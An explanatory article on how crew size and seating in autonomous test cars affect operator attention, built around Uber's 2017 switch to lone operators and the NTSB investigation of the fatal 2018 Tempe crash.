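# Crew size and seating in autonomous test cars, and how they affect operator attention

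## Who sits in an autonomous test car, and what must they do?

An autonomous test car is usually a production car to which a company has added sensors, computers and software. Together these make up the automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is switched on. The company runs the car on public roads to find out where the software fails. Companies have crewed these cars with two people, with one person in the driver's seat, or with one person in the front passenger seat and nobody at the wheel. The choice drew public attention after an Uber test car with one person aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and again in June 2025, when Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat.

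Developers put people in self-driving test cars because they expect the cars to make mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the reasoning in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A system under development will have errors and limits, and it is tested among other road users, so the developer needs safeguards that still work when the software fails, such as a person who can take control.

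How often that person is needed depends on how mature the software is. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Each time an operator switched the automation off, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The simulations predicted 29 contacts that the operator had prevented, or about one for every 210,000 miles, which is some 7,000 hours of watching at 30 miles an hour. In more than 99.9 percent of cases, according to the simulations, the operator's action did not prevent a contact. These are the company's own simulations of a fairly mature system, which Waymo was already running on some trips with nobody at the wheel. An early prototype would presumably need an operator to step in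 far more often.

Test staff are paid to oversee a system meant to do all the driving, whereas an owner using driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot is still the driver.

### Four tasks

The crew's job is to watch the road, monitor the system, take over driving when necessary and log events. Uber's procedures, which the NTSB documented in detail, show what each task involves.

The operator watches the road as any driver would, but without steering. The operator also watches the system, comparing what the car does with what it should do. Uber's staff, for example, had to catch the car running a red light, straying into another lane or leaving its planned route, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The two tasks overlap, but doing one doesn't ensure the other gets done. An operator may see a pedestrian clearly without knowing whether the software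 has detected them. Someone studying a display of the car's planned path knows what the software is about to do, but may miss a person stepping off the kerb.

Taking over means steering, braking or both in place of the automated driving system. Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal whenever the system was driving. In early 2018, when Uber's software detected a hazard that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. No alert sounded when the delay began. According to the NTSB, the main safeguard in an emergency was an operator who had already seen the danger.

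Engineers use the operators' logs to correct the software. Uber's staff tagged notable things outside the car, such as a stopped school bus, as well as odd actions by the system and equipment faults. Uber later fitted a tablet to the centre of the dashboard, where tagging took one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that the operator could record whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Even this simple design draws the operator's eyes off the road just after something unusual has happened.

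### Three ways to divide the work

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber used a two-person crew. The safety operator sat in the driver's seat, kept watch and stood ready to take over. The event tagger sat in the front passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and made notes. The NTSB operations report calls these jobs "pilot" and "co-pilot", and the co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base. A single operator does all of these tasks, or those the company still requires. A passenger-seat monitor is an employee who sits in the front passenger seat, with the driver's seat empty, and can stop the car but has no steering wheel or pedals.

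| | Two-person crew | Single operator | Passenger-seat monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Safety operator; event tagger between notes | Operator | Monitor |
| Watching the system | Both | Operator | Monitor |
| Taking over | Safety operator | Operator | Nobody can drive; monitor can stop the car |
| Logging events | Event tagger | Operator | Monitor, if the company assigns it |
| Controls within reach | Operator: steering wheel and pedals. Tagger: laptop | Steering wheel, pedals, tablet | A means of stopping the car |
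| Where to look | Operator: road. Tagger: laptop and road | Road, with glances at the tablet | Road and any display, from the passenger's side |

An event tagger who sees a hazard can only warn the operator, who then needs time to hear, understand and act. How much the tagger sees depends on the job description. When Uber returned to two-person crews in December 2018, it had the person in the passenger seat monitor the road and the system as a backup, as well as take notes. The second member of a two-person crew may therefore only take notes or also watch for hazards, and a finding about one arrangement may not apply to the other.

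### Why attention fails

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of these stimuli as a person keeps watching. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth first demonstrated this decline in the laboratory in 1948, after the Royal Air Force asked why trained radar observers on anti-submarine patrols were missing U-boats on their screens.

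*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, summarises Mackworth's Clock Test, a monotonous task in which observers watched a pointer move round a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Some people watched for two hours. Detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews. Shalev calls the early fall drastic, which seems too strong for 10 percent. Later work cited in the chapter found similar timing, with the decline complete within 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it in the first 15. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's rules allowed four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break.

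A half-hour rest restored observers' performance to its starting level, and a telephone message in the middle of the watch, urging them to try harder, improved it sharply. Telling people beforehand that part of the watch would be especially dangerous had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, similarly conclude from Mackworth's work that interruptions and feedback on performance help, but simply urging people to be attentive does not. The telephone message both interrupted observers and urged them on, so the interruption probably caused the improvement. If so, telling operators to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

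The 10 percent figure should not be applied to test cars, because a street offers more to look at than a blank dial and a cyclist is easier to see than a skipped step. But Mackworth's observers had 36 signals an hour to help keep them attentive, while Waymo's operators, according to the simulations above, needed to prevent a contact only once in thousands of hours. The operators also took over for many lesser reasons, so they had more to respond to than that figure suggests.

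Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from background noise, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by signal and noise, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports it. A fall in d′ means the observer has become worse at telling signal from noise. If the criterion rises, the observer can tell them apart as well as before but reports less, so correct detections and false alarms both drop. Klein and Feltmate find experiments supporting each explanation from 1963 onwards. They also raise the possibility that observers stop attending for stretches of the watch, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two. The dispute has some practical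 importance, because a remark from a colleague may bring back the attention of an operator whose mind has wandered, but would probably do less for one who sees a cyclist and waits a moment longer than is safe because the system has coped with every cyclist so far.

That second operator is closer to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Complacency develops through experience with a system that works, whereas the vigilance decrement comes with time on watch and can occur without automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial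 monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

People who rarely find a target come to expect nothing, so they miss a larger share of targets, even when they have no machine to trust. In a well-known experiment modelled on X-ray baggage screening, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when fewer than one in a hundred did. The total number of misses can still fall because there are fewer targets to miss. At these rates, searchers viewing a thousand images would miss 16 targets if a tenth of the images contained one, but fewer than three if fewer than one in a hundred did. A better driving system can therefore make the car safer overall even as the operator catches a smaller share of the remaining failures. A developer who assumes that this share will stay the same as the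 software improves will overestimate the protection the operator provides.

Automation also changes where people look. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4 percent of their gaze to the road when driving by hand and 41.2 percent when the car drove itself. Those drivers had other things to do during automated driving, so the study probably exaggerates the effect for someone whose only job is to watch. Cai and colleagues gave their own 34 participants, in a driving simulator, no competing task and expected them to take over when prompted. These participants still looked for long periods at a tablet beside them while the car was driving. Some of this was legitimate, since the tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car was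 perceiving its surroundings, but it means an operator can neglect the road while conscientiously watching the system.

### What a second person could change

A second person might make a difference in three separate ways, and an arrangement can deliver one of them without the others.

A second person can catch hazards the operator misses. Giving two or more people the same monitoring task for this purpose is called human redundancy. If each of two people missed one hazard in ten, and their lapses were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. Lapses in the same car are unlikely to be fully independent, however. Both people have seen the system succeed all evening, both may be tired, and people sometimes put in less effort when others share the responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. The second person can also help only if they are watching the road and have time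 to act on what they see.

A companion may also help the operator stay alert and follow the rules, even without spotting any hazards. Conversation breaks up a monotonous watch, much as the telephone message did for Mackworth's observers, and few people will watch a video on their phone with a colleague sitting next to them. But company may also make the operator less attentive. In Mackworth's experiment, people who had to listen for the telephone while watching the clock did worse overall, although they improved when the message came.

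The remaining effect is relief from other tasks. When an event tagger does the logging, the operator has no reason to look at a screen. If competition between tasks promotes complacency, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, this should help even when the tagger never speaks or looks up. It is also the effect that depends least on having a tagger in the car, because simpler logging equipment can provide some of the same relief.

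The NTSB described Uber's event tagger, the second person in the car, as a means of detecting hazards and a reminder of the operator's duties. It also found that the operator had more to do once the tagger was gone. The investigators were working back from one crash and had no measurements comparing one-person and two-person crews. A monitor working alone in the passenger seat has no colleague to help in these three ways, and no steering wheel.

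## Why did Uber go from two people to one in 2017?

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), required two people in every test car until the autumn of 2017. During September and October it merged the two jobs, and most operators then worked alone. Uber cited simpler logging and the number of cars it could run as reasons for the change. Several operators and trainers thought the change came too early, and some told their managers.

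### What the tablet replaced

Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that in the first months of road testing, the person at the wheel would ideally call out each cyclist, pedestrian or stop sign, and the person with the laptop would check whether the system had detected it. In the NTSB's account, the co-pilot called out the road signs. Either way, two people compared aloud what was on the street with what the software had detected. This gave the operator a reason to keep scanning the road and let them know whether the software had detected a pedestrian ahead.

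Uber trained its operators for both seats. Rafaela Vasquez, who was at the wheel in the Tempe crash, joined in June 2017. She began as an event tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October.

The tablet simplified note-taking, but according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the tagger had also answered the car's requests to identify objects on the road, and that work now fell to the operator. An unnamed software engineer compared the merged job to "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". This is an engineer's impression, and the tablet data from the night of the crash suggest a much lighter load. The NTSB found that Vasquez tagged one takeover and then did not touch the tablet for the remaining 19 minutes. However, this was one quiet trip, which is a poor guide to busier ones, and the tablet data don't record glances at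 the screen.

### The reasons Uber gave

Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do while also watching the road, and that using single operators let it run more test cars. Soon after the crash, a spokesperson had given the news site CityLab a somewhat different explanation, saying Uber had found that it could annotate each intervention from the car's logs back at base, so nobody had to do it during the drive. The spokesperson also called the change a carefully considered step towards higher levels of autonomy.

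These explanations do not fit together very well. If staff could reconstruct everything from the logs, operators had no need to tag anything while the car was moving, yet Uber told them to tag each event as soon as they safely could. Probably the operator's tag marked the moment and someone at base filled in the detail. The logs and the tablet still cannot have captured everything, because Uber kept using two people "for tests in which detailed in-vehicle feedback is important", a spokesperson told Matousek in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*.

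The same spokesperson said Uber had made the change "slowly". The NTSB dates it to a two-month period. According to Wired, Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw new operators' training in Tempe, had to retrain the existing ones in a hurry. He said solo drivers would typically test only the more mature versions of the software, partly to limit how often they had to take over.

Two operators who had shared a car could take out two cars and cover twice the miles, but that extra capacity doesn't show that either would watch the road as well alone. It is also unclear how badly Uber needed it. By March 2018 the Tempe site had 254 operators for 40 cars. At 40 hours a week each, they could work about 10,000 hours a week. The site's overlapping shifts covered about 22 hours a day, or about 6,200 car-hours a week across the fleet. Two-person crews could therefore have filled about four-fifths of the schedule,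 before any allowance for breaks, briefings and absences. Uber may well have had fewer operators per car in October 2017, when it was still hiring, and its other sites probably had fewer throughout, since CityLab put the company's total at about 400 backup drivers and 200 vehicles.

Uber told CityLab that it made the change "after testing", but the testing it described was about whether staff could write up an intervention from the logs. Neither Uber nor the NTSB mentions any study, before the change, of how well a lone operator watches the road. Uber probably never did one, since it would have had good reason to release it after the crash. The division also had no dedicated safety manager who might have asked for such a study. The head of operations held those duties, according to the NTSB, and Uber described the move to one person as an operational decision.

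### Was the tagger a safeguard?

Uber told CityLab that keeping the car safe had always been the job of the person at the wheel, not the passenger-seat operator. But Ryan Kelley, who began operating Uber's cars in Pittsburgh in early 2017, said co-pilots "would be watching the sidewalks to see if anybody is going to dart out" and that having company helped the driver stay alert. A former Tempe operator, whom CityLab did not name, agreed that Uber had removed the second person too soon.

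Both accounts may be accurate, because Uber was talking about formal responsibility and Kelley about what people did in the car. The NTSB's list of co-pilot duties falls somewhere between the two. It includes identifying abnormal driving by the car, which is hard without looking at the road, but it does not include watching for pedestrians. A manager who went by the job description could have concluded that the company would lose little more than note-taking by removing the co-pilot.

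There is some reason for caution about the two operators, since Uber had dismissed both for safety infractions and Kelley disputed his dismissal. But both thought Vasquez bore much of the blame for the crash, so they were not simply making excuses for a colleague.

After the crash, Uber separated the jobs again. Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders’ Guide* (2019) describes the person at the wheel as "solely focused" on operating the car safely.

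### Miles, a new chief executive and a demonstration ride

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, thought the company's survival depended on driverless taxis, because a service that paid human drivers could never compete with them on cost. Companies in the industry were secretive, but they advertised their progress in miles. Barentine told Wired that the goals were "pretty purposely outrageous", and employees recalled leaders demanding that operators "crush miles".

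Uber's fleet drove about 5,000 miles a week at the start of 2017 and 22,000 by the beginning of March, as it grew from 20 active cars to 43, according to leaked figures in IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. By late 2017 Uber claimed 84,000 miles a week. Putting one person in each car instead of two can at most double the miles the same staff covers, so hiring, extra cars or longer running hours must account for the rest of that increase. The first million miles took about a year, to September 2017. Uber announced the second million in December, 100 days after the first, according to The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018).

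Most public information about pressure from Uber's leadership comes from one New York Times article, *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018). Boing Boing (2018) quotes that article, and *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Matousek and Morris, 2018) summarises it, so neither adds independent support.

| Pressure | Date | Original source | Evidence |
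|---|---|---|---|
| Two million test miles, 100 days after the first million | December 2017 | Uber | Company announcement |
| Demands to "crush miles" | During 2017 | Wired | Employees' recollections; Barentine, by name, on the size of the goals |
| New chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, considers closing the division | After August 2017 | New York Times | Two unnamed people familiar with his thinking |
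| Demonstration ride for Khosrowshahi, without human intervention if possible | Planned for April 2018 | New York Times | Unnamed people familiar with the Phoenix operation |
| Target of 13 miles per intervention | Unmet in March 2018 | New York Times | 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people |

The target of 13 miles per intervention is the best supported of the claims about Uber's internal affairs, because the evidence for it is partly documentary. The New York Times compared it with the nearly 5,600 miles that Waymo reported for its cars in California in 2017. Uber objected that miles per intervention does not measure the overall safety of its testing. The objection is fair, because a cautious operator who takes over early lowers the figure while making the street safer. A team that wants a higher figure, or a smooth ride for the chief executive, has a reason to prefer operators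 who are slower to take over.

The demonstration ride and the 13-mile target are unlikely to have caused Uber's original decision to remove the second operator. Uber planned the ride for April 2018 and was struggling with the target that March, about five months after it had removed the second operator. These pressures may later have made managers reluctant to slow the programme down by restoring the second person. The push for miles fits the timing better, as does the plan for a commercial service, which Uber wanted to launch "as quickly as possible" from around October 2017, according to Matousek.

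Khosrowshahi's part in the change is less clear. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that it "corresponded with the change in Uber CEOs" and seemed "more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology" (Hawkins, 2019, *Serious safety lapses led to Uber’s fatal self-driving crash, new documents suggest*). Uber replied that it had made the decision before Khosrowshahi arrived. He took over in August and the crews changed in September and October, which fits Vasquez's timing, but Uber could still have made the decision earlier. If it did, anxiety about the new chief executive cannot explain the change. Vasquez, a recently hired operator, could see when the change came but had no direct knowledge of the reason.

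At the time, some employees understood that Uber made the change because the technology had improved, and others that it did so to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. That is difficult to reconcile with what it told the NTSB, because running more cars with the same number of operators means paying for fewer hours of work per mile.

### The operator's working day

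The Tempe site divided its operators into ten teams. Eight teams worked 8.5-hour shifts five days a week, and two worked 10.5-hour shifts four days a week. Vasquez had asked for one of the longer shifts, from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m., Friday to Monday.

Uber capped driving at ten hours between rest periods. It required a break after four and a half hours of driving and recommended one of up to 20 minutes every two and a half hours. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had one 30-minute break and two ten-minute breaks in each shift, whereas the two operators who spoke to CityLab described one scheduled break, half an hour for lunch. Uber said that operators could also rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to, without consequences, and Wired describes managers in Tempe letting people take breaks as needed. Kelley said that he felt pressure from some managers to skip breaks and cover more distance,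 although Uber never gave operators mileage goals. Practice may have varied from one manager to another.

Operators often drove the same loop repeatedly during a shift. The loop where the crash happened was 11.2 miles long, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode, and those laps made up 18 percent of her driving hours. Kelley found it harder to concentrate on this work than on driving a taxi or a long-distance lorry, because there was nobody to talk to. Hours into a night shift, he could feel his attention fading, and at times he did not trust himself in the car.

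Many operators lost their passengers as well as their co-pilots. Uber's test cars had been carrying paying customers, and operators were expected to act as ambassadors for the technology. Vasquez picked up her last customer in October 2017, the month she began working alone, and Uber stopped carrying passengers in the test cars in November.

Operators did not necessarily spend all of an eight- or ten-hour shift at the wheel. Vasquez had operated the cars for 234 hours, 152 of them in autonomous mode. Even if all 234 hours fell after 25 October, the average was less than three hours per scheduled shift. One operator's total may not be typical, but it is consistent with a site that had six operators for every car. The former operators' accounts of exhaustion may therefore describe the busiest shifts, or the Pittsburgh site, better than an average day in Tempe. Three hours is still far longer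 than the half hour in which detection first dropped in Mackworth's experiments.

Reports of how often an operator had to take over vary widely. The former Tempe operator told CityLab that an hour or two could pass without a takeover, and that this tempted him to look away, because "if anything happens, the car is going to react". At 25 miles an hour, a car that met Uber's 13-mile target would need a takeover about every half hour. Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, reported one every one to three miles, or every few minutes. Different routes and software versions might explain the differences. Takeovers every few minutes would keep a lone operator busy but create a lot to log, while two hours without one would leave little to log and a strong temptation to stop checking.

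Some operators began using their phones. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran had designed the poster at the Tempe site telling operators to leave their phones alone. A colleague driving past saw him photographing an aircraft's vapour trail. Uber fired both men. They told Wired that they would never have taken the pictures with a second person in the car.

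Both had an obvious reason to blame the policy, but Caplinger's lapse of memory shows that operators' own reports of their attention may be badly wrong. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Those months cover both staffing arrangements, and managers checked the video only occasionally, so the total cannot show whether phone use rose when people began working alone. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber also relied on operators to report one another. A lone operator had no colleague in the car to do this.

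### Warnings before the crash

Some employees told managers that a person working alone would be less likely to stay alert to the surroundings over long periods, according to Matousek's summary of the New York Times article. Business Insider reports that a safety driver emailed concerns about the change to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division. Neither account names the employees who raised concerns. Barentine, who spoke under his own name, told Wired that his colleagues in training "were very uneasy". All of these accounts appeared after the crash, so hindsight may have affected people's memories.

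On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Miller emailed his warning to Meyhofer, the division's vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) revealed the email that December. Miller worked on Uber's self-driving trucks and was about to leave for another job. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology, and that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. One car had driven along a pavement for several metres, and he said that the incident was "essentially ignored" until he raised it.

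Miller asked Uber to put two people back in each car, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately. He also thought the company could cut its fleet by as much as 85 percent without slowing development, because the cars were already collecting more data than it needed. After an 85 percent cut, putting two people in each car would have taken less than a third as many operators as putting one in each car of the full fleet. If Miller was right about the data, Uber had little use for the extra cars that single operators made possible. A former analyst in Pittsburgh, who reviewed the incidents that operators flagged, told Wired that he was also baffled by the number of loops.

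Miller's accident figures are much higher than those Uber gave the NTSB. He wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February, or about 14 times. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, excluding the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller was probably also counting scrapes that happened while people were driving manually. If so, part of his complaint was about poor driving, which a second person might do little to prevent. The Information corroborated the email's assertions with 15 former and five current employees, according to Gizmodo. Miller had by then joined a self-driving truck start-up, as MyJoyOnline reported, but he had sent the email before the crash, when no one yet had a reason to look for someone to blame.

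None of the executives replied to him. His superior told him the team would look into it, and Uber later said it had considered his points in the safety review after the crash.

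## What does the Tempe crash show about working alone?

At 9.58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, five days after Miller sent his email, one of Uber's Volvo test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Its sensors recorded the road and a camera recorded Vasquez, so investigators could compare what she and the software were doing at each moment. The records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the drive, so the crash is weak evidence of how a conscientious operator would cope alone.

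### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of the test loop, in the right-hand lane, and had just sped up to about 44 mph after the speed limit rose. Herzberg was crossing from a wide median on the car's left, at a spot with street lights but no crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
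| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object; the software does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; it is too late to steer round her, and the one-second hold on braking begins |
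| 0.2 | 40.5 | The hold ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that each change of classification also erased the record of where she had been, so the software could not determine that she was walking across the road. The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The only alert came a fifth of a second before the collision, so the operator had to notice Herzberg without help from the car.

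### Where the operator was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, while the car was in Uber's garage, the camera filmed Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. The streaming service's records show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m. The car reached the public road at about 9.19.

Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she was attending to the tablet just before the crash. The video and the tablet's records contradict her. But the phone was out of the camera's view once it was in the console, so the NTSB had to infer from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records that she was watching the programme.

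The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds.

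Tiredness and the vigilance decrement do not explain Vasquez's distraction well. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. (Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* gives 45 minutes as the time since her shift began, but she had started work at 7.30 p.m.) More importantly, the programme was already playing when the car left for the street. She had arranged her distraction in advance, unlike Mackworth's observers, who watched properly at first and then got worse.

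Automation complacency fits better. The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of it, and she had already driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. But the NTSB did not report where she looked during earlier shifts, and it found no sign that anyone at Uber had watched video of her before the crash happened. So it is impossible to tell whether she began using her phone as she came to trust the car, as soon as she started working alone, or at some other time.

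### How long an attentive operator had

Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood near the median with a bicycle while a colleague drove the same car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, but knew where to look and had plenty of time. Video from the car's forward cameras shows Herzberg only from about two seconds before impact, although NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found the street considerably brighter than it looks in the video.

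The NTSB did not expect even an attentive driver to spot Herzberg as early as the radar did, because the car was then coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact. At that point, Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's and was within an attentive driver's normal view. According to the NTSB, a driver who began full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

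The driver had somewhat longer than the NTSB estimated. Police tests showed that the car could slow at 0.92 g on this road, or about 29.6 feet per second every second. The NTSB calculated that stopping from 44 mph would take 2.1 seconds, and it seems to have subtracted this from the 3.9 seconds available, which gives roughly its estimate. That method assumes the car had to stop by the time it would otherwise have hit Herzberg. But the car could have stopped later without reaching her, because a car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would have covered in the same time at a steady speed.

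Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, and a deceleration of 29.6 feet per second squared, that is 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet. The car could therefore have covered the first 173 of the 243 feet without braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds, and still stopped in time. A driver who braked after 1.9 seconds would have stopped about 50 feet short of Herzberg. Both figures assume that the driver brakes as hard as possible and that the brakes reach full force instantly, so the driver actually had less than 2.7 seconds to start braking, though probably still more than 1.9.

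The difference of 0.8 seconds matters because people react more slowly when a machine is driving. In *Death By Uber 3*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green cites a simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the participant's lane. People driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, and people supervising automation in about 2.4. A typical supervisor would therefore have braked too late if the limit was 1.9 seconds, but would have stopped just in time if it was 2.7.

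Green believes that even an operator watching the road would probably have hit Herzberg, but accepts that watching would have improved the odds of avoiding her. In another simulator experiment that Green describes, people supervised a car as pedestrians walked beside the road and sometimes crossed. While the car was missing some of those who crossed, the supervisors stayed alert and braked quickly. After a series of trials in which the car detected everyone, most of them hit the one pedestrian it then missed. Uber's car was less reliable than the simulated car was in that series. Vasquez had already taken over once on this trip, 19 minutes before the crash, after the system warned that it was disengaging. An attentive operator in Tempe would therefore have had more reminders of the software's limits than the participants did in their second set of trials.

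Green's argument is about avoiding the crash, but late braking would still have reduced the force of the impact. An operator who began full braking three seconds after the bend would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39. The evidence therefore supports the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, but it does not show that anyone looking at the road would have prevented it.

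### Could a tagger's warning have come in time?

An event tagger had no pedals, so the tagger could only have warned Vasquez and relied on her to react. The NTSB did not estimate how long that would have taken, but her reactions in the crash give some idea. She looked up about one second before impact, began steering about a second later, and braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. The table below uses both reaction times, Green's figures for noticing a hazard, and an assumed half-second for the tagger to shout "Brake!" It assumes the car travels at 44 mph until the operator brakes, then slows at 0.92 g.

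| Who notices Herzberg | Time from the bend to braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, reacting as fast as someone driving by hand | 0.9 seconds | Car stops about 115 feet short |
| Operator, reacting like a supervisor of automation | 2.4 seconds | Car stops about 18 feet short |
| Tagger in 0.9 seconds; operator brakes 1 second after the shout | 2.4 seconds | Car stops about 18 feet short |
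| Tagger in 0.9 seconds; operator brakes 1.7 seconds after the shout | 3.1 seconds | Car hits her at about 27 mph |
| Tagger in 2.4 seconds; operator brakes 1 second after the shout | 3.9 seconds | No braking before impact |

These estimates are rough, but they show how little time there was to talk. A tagger who was already watching the road and shouted at once might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. One who was typing a note on a laptop, or waiting to see whether the car would brake, would have spoken too late. Waiting would have been natural for someone who had seen the car handle many pedestrians correctly.

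A tagger might also have seen Herzberg earlier than the NTSB assumed. The research the NTSB cites on bends describes where people look while they are steering, but a passenger can look elsewhere. Someone who saw her when the radar detected her, 350 feet away, would have had about 4.3 seconds before full braking had to begin, which is enough time for even the slowest combination in the table.

But a tagger's best chance to intervene came long before Herzberg stepped into the road. During the 39-minute drive, a colleague in the next seat, even one working on a laptop, could hardly have missed a programme playing on the console or an operator who looked down for a third of the time. The tagger would have had more than 20 minutes to object after the longest glance. More likely, Vasquez would not have started the programme with someone sitting beside her.

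A colleague might not have objected to Vasquez using her phone, because people who work together sometimes let each other break rules. Vasquez had worked in two-person crews until October 2017. No colleague ever reported her, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of that year. She may have stayed off her phone when she had company, or her colleagues may have seen her use it and said nothing.

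### What the NTSB concluded about the second operator

The NTSB regarded the second operator as a layer of safety redundancy, but it did not determine whether one could have prevented the Tempe crash.

Crew size appears in three of its 19 findings. One is that although the tablet made the work simpler, removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard. Another is that Uber rarely checked video of its operators, and that the staffing change worsened the effects of this poor oversight. The third is that Uber's later return to two people, together with real-time monitoring of operators' attention, "begins to address" the problem.

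The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which the board approved by three votes to none, does not include the change, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The board cited Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also listed three contributing failures at Uber, which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The board also named Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

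The decision to use one operator could reasonably come under any of the three failures at Uber, but the NTSB did not link it to them in its statement of cause. The board also did not set a crew size in its six recommendations. It asked the federal government and the states to make developers show how they will deal with inattentive operators, which a company might do with a second person or by other means. The board treated the staffing change as a loss of protection that made other failings more dangerous, but did not blame the crash on single-operator testing.

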